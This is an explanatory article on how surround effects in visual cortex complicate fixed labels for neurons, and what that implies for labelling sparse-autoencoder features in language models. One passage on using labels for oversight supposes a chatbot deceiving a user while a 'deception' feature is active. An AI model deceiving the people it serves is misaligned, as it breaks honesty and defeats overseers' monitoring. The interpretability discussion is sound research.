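# What contextual modulation in visual cortex teaches about assigning fixed meanings to neural-network features

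## What do neuroscientists and AI researchers mean by a feature?

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both use "feature" to mean a property of the input that some part of a brain or artificial neural network responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle or a mention of a certain city. Neuroscientists arrived at the idea in the 1950s, when they recorded from single nerve cells in the visual system and found that each one fired for a particular kind of pattern. AI researchers now split the internal activity of language models, the systems behind chatbots, into large sets of features and give each a short verbal description called a label. Some hope to use the labels for oversight, which means using an AI system's internal activity to help check and correct its behaviour.

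Neuroscientists have been labelling neurons for longer than AI researchers have been labelling features, with mixed results. Neurons that seemed to detect one fixed thing in early experiments later turned out to respond differently to it depending on its surroundings. Whether language-model features have the same problem, and whether it would matter, depends on what a label describes and how researchers arrive at it.

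### Feature detectors in the visual system

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. An experimenter can place a fine electrode close to a neuron and count its spikes while showing the animal one pattern after another. In mammals, signals from the retina pass through a relay deep in the brain and then reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to receive them.

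Each neuron along this route responds to light in only a small part of the scene. The physiologist H. K. Hartline, working on frogs in 1938, called that part the receptive field. It is the region where a stimulus shown alone makes the neuron fire. A second region, the surround, often lies around it. A stimulus shown only in the surround evokes no spikes, but it can change the neuron's response to a stimulus inside the receptive field. *Receptive fields and suppressive fields in the early visual system* (Carandini, 2004) gives an example from a cat's V1, where a ring of stripes produced no response by itself but substantially reduced the response to a striped disk when placed around it.

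Hartline had tested the retina with small spots of light. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that the laws found this way might be "true and yet, in a sense, be misleading", because a frog's eye might respond to something more specific than light. They moved small objects across the frog's field of view and recorded from the fibres that carry the retina's output to the brain. Most fibres fell into four groups, one each for sharp edges, small dark objects with curved outlines, moving edges and dimming.

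The fibres that responded to small dark objects became the most famous. Such a fibre fired when a dark object smaller than its receptive field came in, stopped and then moved about in jerks, but it did not respond to a long straight edge. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also tested the fibres with a large colour photograph of grass and flowers from a frog's point of view. A fibre did not respond when they waved the photograph about, but it responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object over it. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre did not fire. So even this fibre's response depended on the motion of the background as well as on the object.

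Lettvin and colleagues explained that they named each fibre after the quality that excited it most, and that they took the fibre to measure how much of that quality a stimulus had. Writing in 1964 about the rabbit's retina, the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow and two colleagues agreed with much of the frog work but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (reprinted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

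David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did the same kind of experiment in V1 and discovered partly by accident what a cell there responded to. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, they began with the round light and dark spots that had worked in the retina, but the cortical cells did not respond. In 1958, after hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a faint line of shadow across the retina, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle rather than to the dot.

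Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported on 45 neurons from 24 cats. One cell fired weakly for a small spot at the centre of its receptive field and not at all for a large spot that covered the whole field. A vertical slit of light, one degree of visual angle wide and eight long, made it fire strongly, but the same slit turned horizontal had no effect. They mapped the field and found a central area where light raised the firing rate, with areas on either side where light lowered it. This explained the cell's responses to the slits, because the vertical slit fitted the central area, while the horizontal one covered a little of it and a lot of the areas on either side.

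The explanation amounts to simple arithmetic. Give each point *i* of the image a weight *w*ᵢ, positive where light excites the cell and negative where it inhibits, and let *c*ᵢ be the brightness at that point relative to the background. In the basic model that Carandini describes, the cell's response is then

r = max(0, Σ wᵢcᵢ)

The "max" is there because a firing rate cannot be negative. A horizontal slit makes the sum negative or close to zero, so the cell does not fire.

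Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, extended the survey to 303 cells. They called 233 of them "simple" because a map like the one above roughly predicted their responses. In simple cells with a narrow central strip, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually abolished the response or greatly weakened it. The other 70 cells were "complex", and such maps did not predict their responses. One complex cell did not respond to round spots of any size. Only after trying many shapes did Hubel and Wiesel find that it responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in its receptive field.

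A neuron's tuning curve plots its firing rate against one property of the stimulus, such as orientation. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call a neuron tuned if its response is strongest at one value, or a narrow range of values, and falls off steadily on either side. The peak of the curve gives the preferred orientation, so "detector of vertical edges" is a natural label for a cell whose curve peaks at vertical. In these experiments, though, the curve describes the response to a single bar on an otherwise plain screen.

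Barlow turned findings like these into a general doctrine in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*. Its summary, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, sets out five "dogmas", which Barlow presented as speculative. In the two that matter most for labels, a neuron works something like a word in a dictionary. One is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word stands for. The other is that a high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its "trigger feature" is present.

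Within a few years this was textbook material. Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, wrote of neurons "apparently designed to detect" features that matter to the animal or help to identify objects. The vision scientist David Marr dissented. He accepted that nothing else in the brain observes the cells' activity, but argued that even a complete description of the cells leaves out the purpose of their computation.

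### Directions and dictionaries in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token from that token's old list and information from earlier tokens, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The list computed at one layer for one token is an activation, a vector **x** with D entries, where D is often several thousand.

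Labeling the single entries of an activation, the model's neurons, works badly. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that these neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron encodes many concepts at once. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed vector **d** of length one in the space of activations. Researchers use the projection of an activation onto it, the sum of the products xⱼdⱼ, to measure how strongly some concept is present.

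Superposition is the usual explanation for why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A space of D dimensions has room for only D perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent far more concepts than that. They could do so by using directions that are close to perpendicular, though this causes some interference. For example, suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values gives the correct strengths. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its true strength. With thousands of dimensions, the interference can be far smaller, provided that few concepts are present at a time.

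A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The method descends from a 1996 model of V1, in which Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network to rebuild patches of photographs from a few active units. In a common form the SAE computes

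f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The first line, the encoder, subtracts an offset **b** from the activation, takes M weighted sums of the result (one for each row of W_enc), adds a constant to each, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU). The basic model of a V1 cell does the same arithmetic on an image. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each column of W_dec, which is a direction, by its strength in **f**, then adds the results and the offset to give the reconstruction **x̂**. A dictionary feature is one entry of the learned set, with its direction and its strength on each token. M is usually much larger than D, so there are more dictionary features than dimensions.

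Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the strengths in **f**. A larger λ leaves more strengths at zero. Peng and colleagues also describe a common variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each activation.

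Neither term in the training loss refers to concepts, so the tendency of sparse dictionaries to contain entries that people can understand is an empirical finding. The sparsity penalty can also favour entries that don't match how the model computes. Suppose a model represents colour and shape along two directions at right angles, and the input is a red square. A dictionary with separate entries for "red" and "square" needs two strengths of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single entry for "red square" needs one strength of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. The second dictionary has the lower penalty, even though the model in this example computes with colour and shape separately.

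Researchers first trained SAEs on language models in 2023, using a small one-layer model, and found features for such things as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. By 2024 they had scaled the method up to leading models. That year Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to produce a version of Claude that brought up the bridge in every answer.

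### How a feature gets its label

A large dictionary has far too many entries for people to read through, so language models do most of the labelling. The basic procedure, as Peng and colleagues outline it, goes like this:

1. Run many texts through the model and the SAE, and record how strongly the feature is active on each.
2. Collect texts on which the feature is strongly active, along with some on which it is weak or absent.
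3. Give both sets to a language model and ask for the concept that the first set shares. The answer becomes the label.
4. Ask a language model to mark which texts in a further sample contain that concept, and measure how well its marks agree with the feature's actual strengths. The agreement serves as a score for the label.

Researchers sometimes also test the label by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text and checking whether the output changes as the label suggests it should. The chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge was a demonstration of steering.

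The procedure gives sensible results. One feature from a general collection of text is labelled "Byzantine Empire", and its strongest texts include passages in French and Spanish about the eastern Roman emperors, so the feature does not depend on one English phrase. But the texts the labeller sees limit how broad a label can be. Another feature, from a dictionary for speeches in the US Congress, is labelled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". Its strongest texts include the old line about evil triumphing when "good men do nothing", which does not mention Congress. The label may well include "by Congress" only because every text in the collection was a congressional speech. If the labeller had seen newspaper columns or family letters, it might have chosen a label about complaints of inaction in general. The score in step 4 would not reveal this problem if the further sample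 came from the same speeches.

Neuroscientists work under the same limit. No experimenter can try every picture, and a cell that is silent for spots may fire for a line, as Hubel and Wiesel discovered when they inserted a slide. They had studied 117 of their 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and thought that some of these might have shown complex properties on further study. AI researchers can run millions of texts, while a physiologist has only a few hours with a cell, but this does not help with kinds of text that nobody thought to include.

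### Three senses of "meaning"

When a feature is labeled *vertical edge*, people naturally take its activity to mean that there is a vertical edge. "Mean" can refer to three different things here, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

One meaning of "feature" is the trigger, the inputs that make a neuron or dictionary feature active. For a cell that Hubel and Wiesel described in 1959, the trigger was a vertical slit of light in the right part of the visual field. Tuning curves describe triggers, and so do labels based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

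Another is the information the activity carries, meaning what an observer can correctly infer from it. Suppose that same cell fires at a moderate rate. Either a faint vertical bar or a bright bar tilted a few degrees could produce that rate. An observer who sees only the firing rate cannot tell which it was, even with a perfectly accurate tuning curve. What the observer can infer depends on which stimuli were likely to appear and on what the other neurons are doing.

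The last is the neuron or feature's effect on later processing and output. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the chatbot began to talk about the bridge. A list of texts on which the feature was active could not have shown this effect.

Parker and Newsome drew much the same distinction for the brain. They argued that a neuron's selectivity for a stimulus does not by itself establish that it has a particular role in perception. They asked for further evidence, including that the neuron's firing distinguishes the stimuli an animal has to tell apart, that interfering with the firing changes what the animal perceives, and that removing the neurons impairs perception. Language-model researchers have rough counterparts to all three. To test for information, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a concept from activations. To test for effect,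 they use steering or ablation, in which they remove a feature's contribution and see what changes.

The difference matters when someone wants to act on a label. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might become active while a chatbot is answering a question. The label may fairly summarize the feature's trigger, since the texts that activated it most strongly were all about lies. But the user may have asked for the plot of *Othello*, a play about deception. An overseer wants to know whether the chatbot is deceiving the user, which is a question about the information the feature carries, and whether suppressing the feature would stop the deception, which is a question about the feature's effect.

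## How does the surround change a V1 neuron's response?

In an ordinary scene, unlike in Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, the image extends beyond a cell's receptive field, and what lies outside the field affects how strongly the cell fires. Neuroscientists call this change in response to the same local stimulus contextual modulation. In V1, the surround usually weakens the response, an effect known as surround suppression.

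### The size-tuning curve

To measure surround suppression, experimenters usually use a grating, a pattern of light and dark stripes that drifts across the screen. They first find the orientation, stripe width and speed that make a cell fire most. Then they centre a round patch of this grating on the cell's receptive field, enlarge it from one trial to the next and count spikes. A size-tuning curve plots the firing rate against the size of the patch.

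A tiny patch of stripes produces few spikes. The firing rate rises as the patch covers more of the region that excites the cell, until the patch roughly fills that region. As the patch spreads into the surround, the rate usually falls and then levels off. If the cell only detected stripes in its receptive field, the rate would not fall, because a larger patch still contains everything that was in the smaller one.

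Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, measured such curves in anaesthetised macaque monkeys, with patches from 0.15 to 15.7 degrees of visual angle across. They expressed suppression as the fraction of its peak response that a cell lost when the patch was large:

SI = (R_peak − R_large) / R_peak

A cell that fires 50 spikes per second at its peak and 30 for the largest patches has a suppression index of 0.4. The index was above 0.1 in 260 of the 305 cells analysed. In those 260 cells, the surround's diameter averaged about 3.2 times that of the patch that gave the peak response. For cells near the centre of gaze, the surround averaged 2.5 degrees across and the patch 0.8 degrees. The true ratio is probably larger, because in 123 of the 305 cells the suppression had not levelled off at the largest patch size.

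Cavanaugh and colleagues also tested the cell with a ring of grating, widening the hole in its center. Once the hole covered the whole receptive field, the cell's firing fell back to its resting rate, which confirmed that the surround alone did not excite it.

The surround can be very large. The review *Circuits and Mechanisms for Surround Modulation in Visual Cortex* (Angelucci, Bijanzadeh and colleagues, 2017) reports effects in primates from stimuli 12.5 degrees or more from the centre of the receptive field, though the effects weaken with distance. The receptive field itself may be only one degree across, while 12.5 degrees is a little more than the width of a fist at arm's length.

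There is a little evidence from people too. In *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity*, Self, Peters and colleagues (2016) recorded from two fine wires in the visual cortex of a woman with electrodes implanted as part of her epilepsy treatment. The wires were in V2 or V3, the next areas after V1, and the neurons there showed size tuning and surround suppression much like a macaque's.

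### Orientation and timing

How much the surround suppresses a cell depends on the pattern shown there. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Selectivity and Spatial Distribution of Signals From the Receptive Field Surround*, tested 34 neurons with one grating in the receptive field and another in a ring around it. Each grating could drift in eight directions, and they used all 64 combinations. When the central grating drifted in the cell's preferred direction, a surround that drifted the same way reduced the response by about 40% on average. Surround stripes at the same orientation that drifted the opposite way suppressed the response about half as much. Stripes at right angles had the least effect and sometimes strengthened the response.

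The surround orientation that suppresses a cell most might be fixed at the one the cell prefers in the centre, or it might be whichever orientation the centre is showing. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to show a non-preferred orientation in the centre, which only works in cells that still respond to it. In the broadly tuned cells that did, Cavanaugh and colleagues found that suppression tended to be strongest when the surround matched the central grating, even though the cell preferred another orientation. Angelucci and colleagues cite two other studies with the same result. A uniform texture should therefore produce weak responses in V1, while a place where the orientation changes, such as the boundary of an object, should produce stronger ones.

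Suppression also changes over the course of a single response. Henry, Jazayeri and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits*, kept a grating of the preferred orientation drifting in the receptive field, so that the cell fired steadily. Around it they showed a ring of grating that changed orientation at random every 20 milliseconds and was sometimes blank. Then they worked backwards from each spike to find out what the ring had contained a given number of milliseconds earlier. If an orientation came before spikes less often than the blank ring did, it had suppressed the cell. They found three effects among 106 neurons:

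| Effect of the surround | Neurons that showed it | Average time of peak | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation (a stronger response) from the preferred orientation | 27 | 60 ms | 16 ms |
| Suppression from every orientation | 58 | 55 ms | 23 ms |
| Suppression mainly from the preferred orientation | 84 | 76 ms | 36 ms |

Many neurons showed more than one of these effects, and 15 showed none. The delay between the two kinds of suppression agrees with earlier work. Angelucci and colleagues report that suppression by surrounds of any orientation can begin as soon as the cell starts to respond, and that orientation-tuned suppression follows about 10 to 30 milliseconds later. The first few spikes after a stimulus appears therefore depend less on the surround's orientation than later spikes do.

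### Contrast, gain and the size of the receptive field

The same part of the surround can suppress a cell in one test and excite it further in another, depending on the grating's contrast, the difference in brightness between its light and dark stripes. Suppose a cell's size-tuning curve peaks at 1 degree for a high-contrast grating and at 1.5 degrees for a faint one. Enlarging the patch from 1 to 1.5 degrees then lowers the firing rate at high contrast but raises it at low contrast. V1 cells commonly behave this way, so a receptive field measured with growing patches comes out larger when the patches are faint. Mapping the field with a small bar usually gives a smaller size than growing patches do, because the outer parts of the field can add to a response but can't start one.

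These outer parts may also explain much of the facilitation that experimenters have attributed to the surround. Henry and colleagues found facilitation in 43 of 47 neurons when they moved the inner edge of their ring halfway into the receptive field, but in only 4 when they moved it out to twice the field's diameter. Most of the facilitation therefore seems to come from the edge of the region that excites the cell.

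Cavanaugh and colleagues argued that a change of gain is enough to explain the change in size, so the exciting region need not widen at low contrast. A gain change scales a neuron's whole tuning curve without changing its preferred stimulus. For example, a cell might fire 40 spikes per second for a vertical grating and 20 for a slightly tilted one. If a surround reduces these rates to 24 and 12, the cell still prefers vertical by two to one, and its gain has fallen to 60%. Subtracting 16 from both rates would instead leave 24 and 4, making the cell look much more selective. Cavanaugh and colleagues varied the contrast of the centre and the surround separately and found that division described the suppression best.

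In their model, a narrow region excites the cell and a broad one suppresses it. Both regions have fixed sizes, and the suppressing signal divides the exciting one. Each signal grows as the patch covers more of its region. If low contrast weakens the suppressing signal more than the exciting one, the patch has to grow larger before suppression starts to reduce the response, so the peak of the curve moves to a larger size. The model fitted their data well when only the strengths of the two signals changed. So a cell's measured receptive field can grow or shrink even if the region that feeds it stays the same size.

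Most of the effects described so far could be gain changes of this kind. The size and orientation of the surround would set how much the gain falls, and the reduction would grow over the first tens of milliseconds. But size tuning is normally measured at a single orientation, so it cannot show whether responses to other orientations shrink in proportion. The matching effect suggests that sometimes they do not. If a vertical surround suppresses the response to a vertical centre more than the response to a tilted one, the orientation tuning curve changes shape, and the surround may change what the neuron signals as well as how strongly it fires.

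### Layers and routes

V1 has six layers, and in macaques, signals from the relay between the eye and the cortex arrive mainly in a middle one, 4C. Angelucci and colleagues report that surrounds in 4C are smaller than in other layers, and suppression there is weaker and does not depend on orientation. Suppression is strongest and most sharply tuned to orientation in the layers above 4C. Henry and colleagues partly disagree, because they found orientation-tuned suppression in both halves of 4C. It peaked at 60 to 75 milliseconds in one half and at about 100 in the other.

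The layers also differ in how reliably they respond. Nurminen, Bijanzadeh and Angelucci (2026), in *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits*, presented macaques with gratings from 0.1 to 26 degrees across and measured the Fano factor, which is the variance of the spike count across repeats of the same stimulus divided by its mean. A grating that just filled the receptive field lowered the Fano factor in every layer. Enlarging the grating to 26 degrees raised the factor again by about 17% in the upper layers but made no significant difference in the middle and deep ones. The mean firing rate fell in all layers, so an observer cannot infer from a drop in the mean alone how noisy the response has become.

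These differences between layers help locate the source of the suppression, because signals from the surround could reach a V1 cell by three main routes, which end in different layers.

The feedforward route runs from the eye through the relay to V1. Relay cells have suppressive surrounds of their own, and their receptive fields are smaller than those in V1. A grating of the best size for a V1 cell is therefore too large for the relay cells that feed it, so they pass on less excitation. Angelucci and colleagues also cite an experiment in cats in which blocking inhibition within V1 with drugs did not eliminate suppression from the nearby surround. But in cats and monkeys, suppression in the relay is weak and has little or no orientation tuning, so this route alone cannot explain the tuned suppression in V1.

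Horizontal connections within V1 run for millimetres and tend to link cells with similar preferred orientations, which makes them good candidates for tuned suppression. Two experiments that used light to control neurons in mice gave direct evidence that these connections contribute. In primates, however, a horizontal connection spans a region only two to three times as wide as the receptive field. It is also slow, carrying signals at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second in the upper layers, so a signal takes 10 to 30 milliseconds to travel 3 millimetres. A chain of such connections would probably be too slow to explain how quickly the far surround takes effect.

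Feedback connections to V1 come from later visual areas, where receptive fields are larger. They conduct signals about ten times as fast as horizontal connections. Feedback from V2 covers an area about 5 times the diameter of a V1 receptive field, and feedback from the motion area MT about 25 times. Angelucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which small squares flashed far out in the surround produced their earliest electrical signals in layers 1 and 6, where feedback mainly arrives. Squares flashed in the receptive field produced their earliest signals in layer 4C.

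Researchers had tried to test the role of feedback by cooling or drugging whole visual areas, but the results conflicted. Some found slightly less surround suppression in V1, while others found only weaker responses overall. Silencing a whole area also disturbs every other area it sends signals to. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*. They injected a virus into V2 of three marmosets, which are small monkeys. The virus made V2 neurons produce a protein that silences whichever part of a neuron is under laser light. They then shone the laser on V1 while shielding V2, which silenced the endings of the feedback connections but left the V2 neurons themselves working.

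With the feedback silenced, the average diameter at which cells responded most grew from 1.27 to 1.83 degrees. This may exaggerate the growth, because the researchers had picked the laser intensity that changed each cell's size most. Smooth curves fitted to the data gave a smaller but still significant change, from 1.15 to 1.34 degrees. The suppression index fell from 0.21 to almost zero for the nearby surround but stayed at 0.58 for the far surround, as expected if feedback from V3 and MT produces the far surround's suppression. Responses to gratings that just filled the original receptive field fell from about 44 to 35 spikes per second. In most cells tested at two intensities, more light weakened responses further, so the earlier experiments may have conflicted partly because they silenced different amounts of feedback.

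Zhu, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, studied the routes without silencing anything, by recording from hundreds of neurons at once across all the layers of V1 in two anaesthetised macaques. For each pair of neurons, they checked which one tended to fire first. With small gratings, cells in 4C tended to fire before cells in the upper layers. With large squares extending far beyond the receptive field, this lead shrank by more than half, and cells in the layers that receive horizontal and feedback signals fired relatively earlier. Cells with a stronger contextual effect, meaning that their response to an edge depended more on which side of it the square lay, tended to be in pairs where the upper or deep layers fired earlier. This is only a correlation, and the analysis pooled the layers that receive horizontal and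 feedback signals, so it cannot separate the two routes. Together with the marmoset experiment, though, the results make a purely feedforward explanation unlikely.

### Natural scenes

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, tested the surround with ordinary scenes instead of gratings, which animals rarely see. They simulated a monkey's eye movements across photographs of nature, people and man-made objects, and made movies of what would pass through a cell's receptive field. They showed two awake macaques the movies in round patches one, two, three or four times the diameter of the receptive field. The movie inside the field stayed the same, and only the amount of scene around it changed.

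For each of 61 neurons they calculated how sparse its responses were, that is, how far the cell kept its firing for a few frames of the movie. If rᵢ is the average response to frame *i* and there are *n* frames, sparseness is

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

Suppose a movie has four frames. A cell that fires 5 spikes for each frame has a sparseness of 0%. If it fires 10 spikes for each of two frames and none for the others, its sparseness is 67%. If it fires 20 spikes for one frame and none for the others, its sparseness is 100%.

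Mean sparseness was 41% when the movie covered only the receptive field, and rose to 52%, 61% and 62% as the patch grew to two, three and four times the diameter. In one cell, it rose from 16% to 53%. In the 36 cells that Vinje and Gallant examined more closely, the surround significantly changed the response to 29% of frames, and it weakened responses about 4.5 times as often as it strengthened them. It also made cells' responses less alike. When each cell's responses to the frames were treated as a vector, the average angle between two cells' vectors grew from 51 to 67 degrees, where 90 would mean that the two never fired for the same frame. Angelucci and colleagues cite a 2002 follow-up by Vinje and Gallant to support the idea that a sparser code is more efficient because each spike carries more information about the stimulus.

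A uniform drop in gain cannot explain these results, because multiplying every response by the same number changes neither S nor the angles. The surround must have affected some frames more than others, which makes sense because the scene around the receptive field also changed from frame to frame. It could still have reduced gain by a different amount for each frame. If so, an observer would need to know what was in the surround to tell whether a weak response meant a poor match in the receptive field or a good match that the surround had suppressed.

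It is less clear whether the surround has to be natural. In 22 neurons, Vinje and Gallant found about the same sparseness with rapid sequences of random gratings as with natural movies, although they compared only patches one and two times the width of the receptive field. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* (2014) reports a difference in adult mice. The researchers played a natural movie in the receptive field and surrounded it with either the rest of the movie or a scrambled version, which had the same contrast and mix of fine and coarse detail but no extended contours. Both surrounds reduced firing, but the natural one made the neurons more selective. The two results may be compatible, since gratings are artificial but contain long continuous stripes.

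## Does the surround also change what a neuron's firing tells us?

If the surround only changed a V1 neuron's gain, a label such as "vertical edge" would still describe what the neuron responds to. In symbols, the response would be

r = g(surround) × f(centre)

where f is the tuning curve measured with the stimulus alone and g is the gain. On this formula the surround cannot change which centre stimulus the neuron prefers. Nor can it make the neuron fire for a centre stimulus that evokes no spikes alone, because zero times any gain is zero. Some experiments break these rules. In others the rules may hold, but the gain depends so regularly on one property of the scene that the firing rate carries information about that property.

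### Corners and junctions

In 1995, physiologists tested V1 cells that show surround suppression. They showed each cell a patch at its preferred orientation and added a surround at a clearly different one, such as one at right angles. Many of the cells then fired more than they had for the best patch alone. A gain above 1 could explain that increase, but it could not explain why some cells still responded well when the experimenters swapped the two orientations, since neither part of the pattern was then effective by itself.

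Such a cell might fire for a vertical disc in a horizontal ring and also for a horizontal disc in a vertical ring. Both patterns contain a change of orientation, as at a corner or a junction. The trigger has changed here, and "vertical edge" is the wrong label for it. But Henry and colleagues found that most facilitation seems to come from the edge of the receptive field, so some of these cells may have been summing two weak inputs from inside the field.

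### Figures and the borders they own

In *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, Lamme (1995) filled a screen with short oriented lines or moving dots and recorded from V1 in awake macaques. One square patch differed from the rest and stood out as a figure. Almost every cell fired significantly more for texture elements in the figure than for those in the background.

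The extra firing comes late. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes experiments by Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema in which V1 neurons distinguished line orientations about 40 milliseconds after the display appeared, the boundary of the square at about 80 milliseconds, and the whole square from its background at about 120 milliseconds. When the experimenters removed the visual areas beyond V1, the neurons still distinguished the orientations and the boundary but no longer distinguished the whole square from its background.

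A late rise in gain for figures describes these results as well as a switch from line detector to figure detector does, and the neuron may keep its preferred orientation throughout. What triggers the neuron therefore need not have changed. The information in its firing does change, because late spikes also help an observer tell whether the line belongs to a figure.

Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt (2000), in *Coding of border ownership in monkey visual cortex*, asked whether neurons carry information about which object an edge belongs to. An edge between a light area on the left and a dark area on the right may belong to a light square on the left or a dark square on the right. If the square is much larger than the receptive field, the image inside the field is the same in both cases. Zhou and colleagues recorded from awake monkeys and also showed every display with light and dark reversed.

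In V2 and V4, two later visual areas, more than half the neurons fired at significantly different rates depending on which side of the edge the square was on, compared with 18% in the top layers of V1. Another 48% of those V1 neurons responded to which side of the edge was lighter, regardless of ownership, compared with 20% in V2 and V4. The ownership effect appeared within 25 milliseconds of the start of the response, much sooner than Lamme and Roelfsema's figure effect. In V2 and V4 it hardly changed with the size of the square, for squares up to 21 degrees across.

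*Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex* (von der Heydt, 2015) describes a later experiment that located the source of the effect. Von der Heydt's group broke the outline of a square into eight pieces and kept one edge piece on the cell's receptive field. Most of the other pieces strengthened the response when they were on the cell's preferred side and weakened it when they were on the other side. Without the edge in the receptive field, they evoked no response. So the surround only scales the response, as the formula requires, but the scaling depends on where the object is.

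A single cell's firing rate still doesn't determine which side the object is on. Suppose a cell that prefers objects on the left fires 40 spikes per second when a sharp edge belongs to an object on the left and 20 when it belongs to an object on the right, and that a faint edge halves both rates. A rate of 20 could then mean a sharp edge of an object on the right or a faint edge of an object on the left. A partner cell with the opposite preference would distinguish the two cases, firing at 40 in the first and 10 in the second. Von der Heydt argues that the cortex represents each piece of contour with two such groups of neurons.

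### Firing with an empty receptive field

In mice, neurons often fire in response to a stimulus in the surround alone, although the surround is defined as the region where such a stimulus evokes no spikes. In experiments from 2020, physiologists showed mice a grating with a hole, a grey disc covering the neuron's receptive field. They measured activity by calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein makes neurons brighten as they fire. Among 1,190 neurons in the upper layers of V1, the median peak response was a 30% rise in brightness for the grating with a hole and 25% for an ordinary patch. In layer 4, the main input layer, the hole was far less effective, with a median of 41% among 35 neurons, compared with 220% for the patch.

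The experimenters blurred the edge of the hole and mapped the receptive fields more finely to check that the grating was not leaking into them. Responses to the hole came later than ordinary responses, and silencing higher visual areas reduced them more. They concluded that feedback gives these neurons a second receptive field around the first. A large grating that covers both fields suppresses the neuron.

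Other mouse experiments have produced consistent results. *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1* reports late responses to grey discs on patterned backgrounds, strongest in the layers that receive feedback. Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues (2018), in *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse*, also recorded a response to a grey disc that covered the receptive field. Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, traced feedback from the neighbouring area LM to V1. This feedback was relatively suppressive when its source and target represented the same part of the scene and relatively facilitating when they represented different parts.

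Here the trigger has clearly changed, since either a patch of stripes or a gap in the stripes can make the neuron fire. An observer who sees it fire can infer that the centre differs from its surroundings, but not which of them has the stripes. It is uncertain how far this applies to monkeys. Cavanaugh and colleagues saw firing fall to the resting rate once the hole in their ring covered the receptive field. Anaesthesia may explain this, since their monkeys were anaesthetised and anaesthesia weakens the responses to a hole in mice. But von der Heydt's outline pieces also evoked no response by themselves.

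Illusory contours are a more specific case of this. Suitably arranged partial circles make people see the edges of a shape where the page is blank, and mice trained to judge the orientation of real edges can transfer the skill to illusory ones. Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, recorded from mouse V1 neurons whose receptive fields lay entirely in the blank gap between the partial circles. In their imaging data, 43% of 310 such neurons responded when a real bar crossed the gap, and 21% responded to an illusory bar.

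They then looked for neurons that respond to the illusory bar as a whole. Two images each suggested a diagonal bar. Swapping their bottom halves produced two control images with the same parts but no bar. About 4.3% of upper-layer neurons responded to one of the bar images and to neither control.

Each part also appears in a control, so the controls rule out a neuron that responds to just one part, but not one that adds up two parts and fires when the sum passes a threshold. If each of the right halves contributes 1 and the neuron needs 1.5 to fire, it will fire only when both halves are present. Shin and colleagues had other evidence against this explanation. The neurons' receptive fields were not unusually large, and many lay entirely outside the gap. The neurons also preferred real bars at the same angle as the illusory one, and seemed to receive more input from higher visual areas than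 neurons that responded to the separate parts did.

To test whether the V1 population as a whole responded similarly to illusory and real bars, Shin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the four images apart using V1 activity. They then tested it on activity evoked by images with real edges, each overlapping equally with one bar image and one control. The classifier chose the bar image 51% of the time and the control 22%. In a similar analysis of imaging data from about 2,000 neurons per session, setting the activity of the illusory-bar neurons to zero eliminated the preference for the bar image.

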